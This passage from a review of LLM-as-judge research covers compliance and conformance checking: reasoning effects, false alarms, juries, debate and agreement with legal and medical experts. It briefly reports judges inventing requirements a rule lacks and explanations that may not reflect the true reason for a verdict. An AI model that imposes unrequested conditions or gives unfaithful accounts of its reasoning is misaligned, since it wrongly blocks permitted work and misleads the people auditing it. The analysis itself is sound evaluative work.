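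Reasoning can also destroy useful information. Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for every score it could give. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking the most likely score with taking the average weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a judge is nearly certain to give one answer a 7, but has a 60% chance of giving another a 7 and a 40% chance of giving it an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.0 and 7.4.

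Writing out reasoning first made the probabilities bunch around one score, because the score then followed from a single line of argument. When Wang and colleagues used the average score, weighted by probability, judging without reasoning matched human preferences better in 30 of 40 cases. With Llama 3.1 8B scoring each answer separately, accuracy on one test collection was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Reasoning mostly helped when the judge picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. The same mechanism could affect conformance verdicts, but these tests measured preference judgments, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

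The loss matters most to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on detecting unsafe text and on detecting answers that a reference text does not support. The second task is close to conformance judging. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of acceptable items, a fine-tuned safety judge caught 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

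The cause was that judges that reasoned were nearly certain even when they were wrong, so raising the threshold did not separate their mistakes from their correct flags. On one collection of questions about COVID-19, where reasoning produced few false alarms to begin with, reasoning instead raised the share caught from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning raised it to 79.2%, and on the other collections averaging roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. An operator can average scores this way only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities, because confidence stated in words worked much less well.

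### Reasons for rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by the main reason given:

| Reason in the explanation | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program fails a condition that the requirement does not contain | 14.1% |
| The program is wrong at a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
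| The program breaks a condition that the judge misread | 11.7% |
| All others, including speed, style and rounding | 12.8% |

The explanations in the largest group often included no input on which the program would fail. Jin and Chen propose requiring a judge to give such an input and cite the exact clause that the program violates. Judges may invent conditions in compliance work too, by demanding a document or procedure that good practice recommends but the regulation does not require.

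Some of these reasons may have been right. When Farrag investigated supposedly correct programs that the newer judges had rejected, 39 more turned out to be defective, and in 29 of them a judge had named the defect. Jin and Chen's classification assumes that every program labelled correct is correct, so it counts such valid objections as errors.

Missed violations have other causes. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models checked programs for properties such as memory safety. In 44% of 1,069 missed violations, the model had not considered the input or path that triggers the fault. The share was 68% for memory errors, where the models typically followed only the program's normal execution path. A prompt that asks the model to consider unusual cases might reduce these misses, but it could also encourage the invented conditions and boundary errors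 that cause many false alarms.

### Whether explanations match the verdict and the fault

An auditor who reads a judge's explanation needs to know whether it supports the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check this without judging the program itself. The number of answers with contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 24 under the explain prompt to 39 under the repair prompt for GPT-4o's own answers, and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini's. Each prompt produced at most about 1,470 answers per model, so such explanations were rare for GPT-4o and fairly common for Gemini.

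GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to contradict themselves in opposite ways. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, the model rejected the program and then described it as correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147, the model accepted the program and then listed defects. A plausible reason for the contradictions is that the verdict comes before the explanation. The model may first analyze the program closely while writing the explanation, and if that analysis shows the verdict was wrong, the format doesn't allow a correction. If so, a contradiction would be a good reason to have a person review the item.

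Jin and Chen also tested whether explanations of correct rejections name the real fault. Depending on the model and collection, 91% to 100% of the explanations described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, but only 38% to 75% named the right type of fault. The symptom test is easy, because "the program gives wrong results" is true of most faulty programs. The test for the type of fault may be too strict. In the paper's own example, a loop should run until a number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The explanation points to that exact condition, but it counts as a failure because it calls the fault "missing logic" and the answer key calls it "value misuse".

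Farrag measured whether the explanation locates the planted defect, which is closer to what a developer needs. Other models, used as assessors, classified 99.5% of the explanations as locating it. These assessors had also correctly classified all 120 control explanations, including 30 rewritten to blame a line that was not at fault. The newer models probably account for part of the improvement and the different measure for the rest.

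An explanation written after the verdict can identify the fault without having influenced the verdict, but reasoning written first can influence it. Chegini and colleagues observed this by cutting the reasoning off after each word and reading the probability of each verdict at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of the wrong verdict, "unsafe", rose from 9% before the reasoning to 99% at the end.

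Reasoning that influences a verdict may still omit other factors that influenced it. Jin and Chen cite earlier research on such "unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting". An auditor can check whether an explanation is correct, but cannot conclude from the text alone that it is the reason for the verdict. Testing this requires changing the item or the rule and seeing whether the verdict changes accordingly.

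### Checking a rejection by running the repair

Jin and Chen use a model's proposed repair to check its verdict. When the model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, their software runs both versions on the collection's tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. If both versions pass and behave identically, the repair was unnecessary, so the software changes the verdict to "conforms". It does the same if only the original passes. If only the repair passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the software prompts the model again, up to twice, and keeps the rejection if the case is still unresolved.

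Averaged over the five models, this filter cut false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Missed violations rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. These gains are much larger than those from most prompt changes, but the filter had access to the same tests that define the right answer, and anyone who has those tests can run them directly and has little need for a language model's verdict.

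Farrag therefore reran the filter with only the examples printed in the requirement, which any reviewer would have. On the audited Python programs, it worked as well as with the full tests, which had cut false alarms from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the filter kept a rejection because the repair and the "correct" program gave different outputs. The requirement supported the repair's output in 57 of these cases and the original program's in two.

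Giving the judge the test results to read had less effect than the filter, because in the filter software runs the comparison and can overrule the judge. When Farrag added the outcomes of the printed examples to the repair prompt, false alarms fell by 1.5 points, and with the corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

A regulation usually can't be run like code, but a judge can still describe a concrete case for someone to check. For the altered X-38 requirement, the case would be a system that meets the requirement but not the specification. If the judge cannot describe such a system, an engineer has good reason to doubt the rejection.

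## Experiments on panels, debate and arbiters

The three-agent prompt of Masoudifard and colleagues had the highest F1 in all eight of its comparisons, but the model wrote all three agents' parts in a single reply. Other compliance systems use a separate model call for each judge, which makes them a better test of what additional judges contribute.

### A jury chosen for each case

AutoLaw, Nguyen and colleagues' jury system, picks the jurors that did best on the stored scenario most similar to the new case. To build the store, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write scenarios for 25 offences under five Singapore regulations, on trains, parking, smoking, alcohol and chewing gum. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the scenarios until other models overlooked the violation, producing 3,150 scenarios. In one, a driver uses a season-ticket parking space but cannot display the ticket because someone stole their wallet.

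A stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, is told that every stored scenario is a violation and scores the jurors' answers from 0 to 1. The jurors picked for a new case receive the matching scenario, with the answer "Yes", before they take a majority vote.

Retrieved rules that do not fit the case can mislead the jurors. In a preliminary test, a model received rules about alcohol for a case of misconduct on a train. It correctly found no alcohol offence and then concluded that nobody had broken the law.

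Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on the Singapore scenarios and on unfair clauses from the terms of service of platforms such as YouTube and eBay. The jurors were small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 14B) and fine-tuned versions of the first three, each acting as a judge, lawyer or prosecutor. For each test set, the researchers drew three pools of six jurors at random. The table shows the percentage of violations caught.

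| Test set | Pool | Best single juror | Five random jurors | One selected juror | Five selected jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 78.5 | 67.5 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| Singapore | 2 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Singapore | 3 | 72.2 | 67.1 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Unfair terms | 4 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Unfair terms | 5 | 90.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| Unfair terms | 6 | 92.2 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 88.7 |

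AutoLaw's panel of five selected jurors beat the best single juror in the pool by 6 to 13 points in four of the six pools. The best single juror did better in the other two, although the paper states that AutoLaw had the highest rate in every case. The percentages fit a set of 231 clauses, which would mean the panel trailed by four clauses in one of those pools and eight in the other.

Most of AutoLaw's gain comes from using a selected juror and its example, not from having a panel. Averaged over the six pools, replacing one random juror with one selected juror and its example raised the share caught by 17.6 points. Going from one selected juror to five added 2.0 points. Adding roles to juror selection had no consistent effect. It slightly lowered the share caught in two of the three Singapore pools and raised it in the third.

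The larger problem is that every test item is a violation, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms. A juror that always answered "Yes" would score 100%, and an example that ends in "Yes" may push jurors toward that answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to edit Llama's knowledge of the law. The most successful method scored well on the violations, apparently because the edited model answered "Yes" to everything.

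In a third test, on real cases from Singapore newspapers, AutoLaw detected 98% to 100% of the violations. The reports often mention that officers fined the offender, which reveals the correct verdict. The scores are also consistent with a set of only 42 cases, in which the difference between 98% and 100% is one case.

### Debate about network packets

Rahman and colleagues tested AICCE, their system for checking packets against the IPv6 standard, on both compliant and non-compliant packets. They took 1,500 packets from a recording of real internet traffic, treated them all as compliant, and then put one to three violations, such as a version number other than 6, into each of 300 packets. AICCE assigns a separate agent to each relevant section of the standard. In a debate, a further call re-examines the disputed section and the conflicting reasons, for up to five rounds. A packet passes only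 if it passes on every section. All the agents in a run use the same model.

Debate raised accuracy for all 16 models, but in different ways. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| Judge | Accuracy, no debate | Accuracy, debate | Missed violations (of 300), no debate | Missed violations, debate | False alarms (of 1,200), no debate | False alarms, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
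| o1 | 95.7% | 99.8% | 44 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 95.7% | 240 | 14 | 107 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 94.1% | 159 | 54 | 2 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.0% | 93.6% | 101 | 93 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2% | 90.3% | 3 | 140 | 1,014 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% | 79.5% | 60 | 202 | 706 | 107 |

With debate, GPT-4o became stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash became far more lenient. Without debate, Gemini flagged 1,014 of the 1,200 good packets, a likely result when one false alarm on any section fails the whole packet. Debate removed nearly all of these false alarms, but the system then passed almost half of the altered packets. Debate raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 30 points, but it still ended just below the 80% that a judge would score by passing every packet.

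The debate also has the model reread the disputed section. Rahman and colleagues did not test rereading without the other agents' reasons, so the gain may come from rereading rather than from the exchange. GPT-4o did better in AICCE's other mode, where agents translate the standard into a Python script and software runs it on every packet, with no debate over packets. The script was right on 96.6% of packets and took about a tenth of a second for each, compared with 94.1% and five seconds for the debate.

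### Two checkers and an arbiter

*A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements* (Das, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two models, Mixtral 8x7B and Command R+, each list the requirements in a software project that violate the GDPR or the EU's Data Act. When only one model flags a requirement, an arbiter, Claude 3 Opus, examines that model's reasons and asks the other to reconsider. The arbiter then compiles a final report. An expert is supposed to review the report, but the researchers switched this step off when they tested the system on 20 projects.

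Das and colleagues compared the system with a single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and stronger model than either checker. Each listed 219 GDPR violations across the 20 projects. The system listed more in four projects, a result they emphasise, and Gemini listed more in five. For the Data Act, Gemini listed 196 violations and the system 190. Das and colleagues classify some of Gemini's additional flags as false alarms, which favours their system. The comparison includes no independent count of the violations in each project, so it cannot show how many either system missed.

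The arbiter's requests mostly push toward more flags, because they go to the checker that did not flag a requirement. On a video search project, Mixtral's GDPR flags rose from 21 to 22 after the exchange, and the project's final lists still contained five false alarms. In another project, however, the exchange removed a false alarm.

None of these three systems was compared with a single model given the same number of calls. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, since they compare panels of equal size and report each juror's score, but they did not try sampling the best juror five times with the same stored example. Rahman and colleagues have no single-agent baseline, because their version without debate already uses one agent per section. Das and colleagues have a single-model baseline, but it differs from the panel in both model and cost. The compliance experiments therefore show that particular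 systems work on particular test sets, but not that several judges do better than one given the same number of calls.

### Panels that read a debate first

Controlled experiments on general questions separate the steps better. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) tested panels on 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each. Less capable models judged which statement was true before and after reading the debate. Panels of three or seven of these judges then voted or deliberated for three rounds.

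The researchers gave about half the judges a false belief about the topic and the rest a true one. In every panel, one side outnumbered the other by one judge, and the majority held the true belief in half of the panels. Accuracy near 50% therefore results from the design and does not mean that the judges were guessing. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Judges | Procedure | Three judges | Seven judges |
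|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority vote | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Vote weighted by stated confidence | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Deliberation, free to disagree | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Deliberation, agreement required | 44.0 | not tested |
| Mixed models | Deliberation, free to disagree | 63.1 | 64.3 |

Deliberation did not make the panels of identical models more accurate. When the judges had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% before deliberation to 44.0% after, a statistically significant drop. Most of the drop came from panels that had started with a majority on the correct side, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any procedure.

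The mixed panels drew on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. With seven judges, deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered the accuracy of identical panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference between mixed and identical panels was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the gain to the mixture of models. First, the mixed judges also had different demographic personas, unlike the identical ones. Second, Carro and colleagues never had the mixed panels vote. The figures for free deliberation are averages over individual judges, so they rise whenever dissenters join a majority that was already right. A simple vote would have captured that part of the gain without discussion.

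Judges that read the debate alone resemble an arbiter that receives one analysis in favour of each verdict. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the two sides. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models hardly changed or gained slightly. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team that plans to use a model as an arbiter can test this on its own labelled items by comparing the model's verdicts with and without the analyses.

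### Picking the best of five answers

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared four ways of choosing among five small models' answers to 270 questions of fact, reasoning and specialist knowledge. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five answers in one prompt and picked the best. In another, a model ranked the answers, and in a third, a model scored them against criteria. In the last, each answer had a defender in a debate, and GPT-4o chose the winner. GPT-4o then graded the results. The single-prompt pick won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%.

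GPT-4o chose the simple method's answer and then graded it against the other methods' answers, so its grades partly confirmed its own choice. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o's grades 68.4% of the time. Kaushal and Singh call the winning method "best single", but it uses five models and a sixth call to choose among their answers. In conformance judging, the equivalent would be a panel whose members first answer independently, followed by an arbiter. The experiment compares a simple arbiter with more elaborate ones and has no single-model baseline.

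The result is weak evidence about two-way verdicts. Answers to open questions differ in detail and completeness, so a selector can raise quality by picking the fullest one. Five conformance verdicts contain at most two different answers, and choosing between them means deciding the case. The grades also reflect which answer GPT-4o preferred, and GPT-4o can prefer a wrong answer. The finding that the debate did not justify its cost may still apply to conformance verdicts. The debate used two and a half times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) as the simple pick, and it won only 15.1% of the time even on the questions where the five models disagreed most.

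### Why discussion can lower accuracy

Judges that are right sometimes switch to the majority's wrong answer. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that a judge in the minority changed its answer in 25.1% of cases during free deliberation, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Minority judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In the mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, and they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The planted beliefs may account for part of this, since the judges had instructions both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A conformance judge has no such instructions, though a majority of judges can share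 a misreading of a clause learned in training.

Discussion can also lose facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the background to disputed moral and news questions into short facts, gave each agent some of them and tracked which facts still appeared in the agents' statements after each round. With GPT-4.1, the statements after three rounds contained 47% of the important facts on the moral questions and 32% on the news questions, even though every agent could read all the others' statements. When each agent passed its statement along a chain instead, the share on the news questions was 27%. Newer models kept more when every agent could read all the statements. Gemini 3 kept 77% on the moral questions and 65% on the news questions, and Qwen 3.5 kept 78% and 72%.

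A fact missing from the last statement may still have influenced it, and moral questions have no answer key to show whether the loss led to wrong conclusions. In conformance judging, however, a verdict can depend on one date or one exception. AICCE limits the risk of losing such details by including the packet and the section of the standard in every debate call. The closing round of the three-agent prompt lacks this safeguard because it contains only the merged analysis.

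Early errors in a debate tend to persist through later rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed panels of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and gave them questions on common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. Each agent answered, then revised its answer twice after reading the others. Most agents that began with a wrong answer kept a wrong answer, and more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The majority vote was less accurate after the debate than before it in 21 of 30 combinations of panel and question type.

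The debate format helps explain why mistakes persist. Each new prompt contains the agent's own previous answer and those of its peers, so a first-round mistake returns in every later round as an argument. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but the agents still abandoned right ones. The experiment does not show how much of the persistence comes from the debate, because some questions are too hard for these models. A comparison with agents that revise their answers alone would separate the two causes.

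### The case for several judges

A panel is useful when an operator does not know which judge is best. In all six AutoLaw pools, a vote of five random jurors caught more violations than the average juror, by 3 to 9 points, but fewer than the best one. An operator with labelled test items can find the best juror and use it alone, but an operator without them might pick the worst, which in one pool caught only 32% of the unfair terms.

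Mixing model families on a panel helps if the models are of similar quality. GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% of the general knowledge questions correctly. When Wynn and colleagues put it on a panel with two copies of the much weaker Mistral 7B, the panel's vote was right 65.8% of the time before the debate and 58.8% after. The mixed panels that gained in the study by Carro and colleagues had no member as weak as Mistral 7B.

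If judges discuss before giving their verdicts, nobody can recover what each would have concluded alone. Recording independent verdicts first requires nothing extra, and the operator can still take a vote, weight it by confidence or start a debate later. In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighting by confidence was the most accurate method for identical judges, although its lead over the plain vote could be chance.

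The recorded verdicts also show where the judges disagree, which can help an operator choose which items to send to a person. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of items and are both wrong on 4%, so an expert who settles every disagreement correctly would cut the error rate from 20% to 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, they disagree on 19% of items and are both wrong on 10%. The expert then reviews fewer items, but the error rate falls only to 10%. That is still better than reviewing the same number of items chosen at random, which would leave an error rate of 16%.

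In the GDPR lists from Das and colleagues, Command R+ flagged 197 requirements on the first pass and Mixtral flagged 199, with 166 in common. A reviewer could start with the 64 requirements that only one model flagged, but this would miss some errors, since both models raised false alarms on one project's requirements and the reviewer would not see a violation that neither model flagged. None of these experiments measured how often disagreement between judges indicates an error in a compliance verdict. An operator would need to measure this on labelled items before accepting unanimous verdicts without review.

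### What the extra calls buy

The table compares a simpler and a more elaborate procedure from each study. It leaves out retrieval and, for Carro and colleagues, the writing of the debates that the judges read.

| Study | Simpler procedure | Calls | More elaborate procedure | Calls | Effect of the extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One selected juror | 1 | Vote of five selected jurors | 5 | 2.0 points more violations caught |
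| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | One agent per section | 1 per section | Debate on disputed sections | about 1.2 debates more per packet | Accuracy up 4.7 points |
| Das and colleagues | One prompt to a stronger model | 1 | Two checkers and an arbiter | at least 12 per project | Same number of GDPR flags |
| Carro and colleagues, identical judges | Vote of three | 3 | Deliberation among three | 12 | Accuracy down 3.8 points |
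| Carro and colleagues, identical judges | Vote of seven | 7 | Deliberation among seven | 28 | Accuracy down 8.2 points |
| Kaushal and Singh | Five answers and a selector | 6 | Debate among five defenders | about 21 | Far fewer wins |
| Wynn and colleagues | Vote of three | 3 | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 9 | Accuracy down in 21 of 30 cases |

Counting calls underestimates the computation that discussion requires, because each later prompt also contains what the other judges wrote. AICCE limits this computation by debating only disputed sections, but a model whose agents often disagree still needs many debates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed 2.9 debates per packet, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4o.

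AutoLaw does most of its computation before it judges its first case. Scoring a pool of six jurors on all 3,150 scenarios takes 18,900 juror calls, plus 3,150 calls to the model that scores them. If the regulations changed, the affected rules would need new scenarios and new scores, so the method suits stable rules and a large volume of cases.

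## Comparisons with human assessors

Researchers compare LLM judges with human assessors when no test can settle the verdict, as with most of the EU's AI Act. The assessors disagree with each other, so some of a judge's apparent errors are only differences of opinion.

### Legal experts on the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench*, the source of the traffic-safety example, contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems. Marino and colleagues generated them with GPT-4.1 mini, which first described a high-risk system for one of eight uses, such as credit scoring or exam monitoring. It then drafted ways for that system to breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote the documentation that the provider might give an assessor. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards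 compliance and the rest towards violations.

Six annotators (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5, and three of them read each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but it works for more than two raters. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who tended to score low (an average bias of 0.92 points) and one who tended to score high (0.60 points). Without their scores, alpha would be 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid choosing data after seeing the results.

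Ten models then rated the same excerpts under nearly the same instructions, although only the humans could look things up. The table compares each model's scores with the median of the three human scores.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Scored above the median | Scored below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
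| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. Its kappa of 0.863 is well above the annotators' alpha of 0.651, but the two numbers have different targets. A median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. If the annotators' errors are independent and equally large, an alpha of r implies that a fourth annotator of the same quality would agree with the average of the other three at about

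r × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

An alpha of 0.651 gives a value of 0.74. Five of the ten models score higher and five score lower, so the best models are closer to the middle opinion than a typical member of this team would be, though the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

Marino and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using 60 excerpts scored by three annotators. It removed one annotator at a time and checked whether the model's scores were closer to the other two annotators' scores than the removed annotator's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. A model can easily outperform an unusually strict or lenient annotator in this test, so passing does not show that it understands the law better than a careful lawyer.

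### Leaning towards compliance

Half of the models scored excerpts above the median more often than below it, and o3 mini scored above it on 65 of the 120 excerpts. The other half scored below the median more often. A tendency to score towards compliance is more dangerous than the opposite tendency if nobody reviews the documents that pass.

GPT-4o ranked the excerpts as well as GPT-5 did, but its scores were 0.46 points too high on average. Marino and colleagues tried to correct this by telling it to be "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair". This reduced the average excess to 0.13 points, but weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, the average error grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points, and the rank correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.791. Lowering every score by a similar amount would hardly have changed the ranking, so the harsh prompt evidently also changed which excerpts GPT-4o scored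 lowest, making the ranking worse. An operator with labelled examples could instead keep the original prompt and raise the passing score, which leaves the ranking intact.

### What generated documents and three opinions can establish

The annotators gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. They saw fewer violations than intended. Two thirds of the excerpts were supposed to depict a violation, but only 39% of the 360 ratings were a 1 or 2, while 43% were a 4 or 5. The traffic-safety document, which was meant to depict a violation, received low to middling ratings.

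*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* tests judges on scenarios about UK financial promotions. A model wrote each scenario to fit a target verdict, which then served as the answer key, and no outside annotator checked the key. This is a poor substitute for expert opinion because a scenario may not fit its target verdict, and a judge that disagrees with the key may then be right.

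The median hides dissent. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the annotators gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 for compliance with the article on risk management. A model that answers 5 matches the median, even though one of the three trained annotators thought compliance very unlikely. With only three annotators, replacing one could reverse the "right" answer. The annotators also had no court rulings or finished technical standards for the AI Act to guide them in September 2025.

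The most important limit is that *AIReg-Bench* cannot show whether a model notices what a company left out of its documentation. The instructions to the generator ruled out violations that consist of missing details, so each excerpt was supposed to disclose the facts that make the system non-compliant. The benchmark can still show that a model weighs disclosed facts much as the median of three readers would.

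### Reporting checklists in medicine

Articles in medical journals provide a second test. The PRISMA standard lists what systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies, must report, and CONSORT does the same for randomised trials. The test uses real articles, which violate a standard if they omit a required item.

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, gave ten models the text of ten reviews and the PRISMA checklist. GPT-4o passed 66% of the items the reviews had omitted and wrongly flagged 3% of those they had reported. GPT-5 passed 14% of the omitted items but wrongly flagged 23% of the reported ones. The two models differ in the same direction on *AIReg-Bench*, where GPT-4o scored too high and GPT-5 slightly too low, so whether a model is lenient or strict seems to depend more on the model than on the subject.

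The models' average accuracy was about 79% when they were given the checklist, whether as plain text or in one of three structured formats. Without it, their accuracy fell to 45%, which is worse than guessing. They were then right on 55% of the reported items and 31% of the omitted ones. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from answers that were missing or attached to the wrong item number.

Kataoka and colleagues then ran Qwen3-Max, an open model, on all 120 reviews in a collection about rehabilitation. It found 49% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 5% of the reported items. These rates imply a kappa of about 0.49 and that about 85% of its flags were right. An editor could trust most of the flags, but half of the omissions would get through. The errors varied widely by item:

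| PRISMA item | Omissions that the model passed | Reported items that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for which the authors sought data | 68 of 68 | 0 of 52 |
| Methods for tabulating or displaying results | 92 of 92 | 0 of 28 |
| Information sources | 49 of 52 | 0 of 68 |
| Access to the review's protocol | 49 of 105 | 3 of 15 |
| Search strategy | 19 of 58 | 33 of 62 |
| Studies excluded despite seeming eligible | 23 of 101 | 2 of 19 |

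For the first two items, the model answered "reported" every time, so its verdicts did not distinguish complete reporting from incomplete reporting. This is probably because almost every review mentions its outcomes and has tables, but the standard requires more than that. The item on information sources, for instance, requires the date of the last search as well as the names of the databases. A judge that checks only whether the topic appears will pass a review that covers it incompletely. Among the items in the table, false alarms were common only for the search strategy. Authors often put the full search terms in a supplementary file, which a judge that reads only the article doesn't see.

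He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on 150 trials and obtained worse results. Two methodologists labelled 37 items per trial as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. About 15% of the 5,550 labels were "non-compliant". GPT-5 mini had the highest F1 for identifying non-compliant items, at 0.385. GPT-4o scored 0.166, below the 0.265 that a judge would get by flagging every item.

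The highest kappa was 0.282, but this figure is hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a reported kappa of 0.280 and an accuracy of 80.6%. Because 70% of the labels are compliant, that accuracy implies a kappa of at least 0.36. The researchers may have averaged kappa over items or articles, which could explain the difference. The F1 scores for violations lead to the same conclusion and don't have this problem.

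The output format accounts for part of the lean towards compliance in this study. He and colleagues asked each model to list only the non-compliant and inapplicable items, and their software counted everything else as compliant. Any item a model overlooks therefore counts as compliant, and oversights become more likely as the list of rules grows. Requiring a verdict on every item would separate deliberate passes from oversights.

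In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, four models rated adherence to PRISMA higher than human experts did, by an average of 23% to 30%. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* covers 110 papers and uses a 26-item checklist for economic evaluations. The model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' in 25% of cases, and kappa for single items ranged from −0.07 to 0.43. The reviewers found no case of the model inventing information, so the disagreements were about whether the text was adequate.

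*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 rheumatology articles with STROBE, a checklist for observational studies. The journal version gives an overall agreement of 85% and an AC1 of 0.826. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and, unlike kappa, stays high when nearly all items have the same label. These figures pool every pair of raters, including pairs of humans, so they do not measure the models' agreement separately. Of 189 articles, only these 17 had a complete checklist supplied by their authors, and such authors probably report more carefully than most.

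### Company documents cut into passages

This tendency can reverse when the model sees only fragments of documents. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) tested five models on 45 real documents from one organisation, including security policies, legal agreements and annual reports. Compliance analysts had already decided whether the organisation met each of 240 controls, which are questions drawn from regulations, such as whether staff have assigned roles in responding to security incidents. For each control, a search retrieved a few passages, and the model answered "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence".

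Roman and colleagues first used a direct prompt to compare passages of 200, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 characters, and concluded that longer passages were better. When they added worked examples to the prompt in a second round, 800 characters gave the best results for all four models tested. GPT-4's verdicts can be reconstructed from the published percentages, which fit a total of 183 controls (108 of them compliant) rather than 240. The table counts "no evidence" as a flag, as the final version of the system does.

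| Prompt | Passages | Violations caught (of 75) | False alarms (of 108) | "No evidence" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
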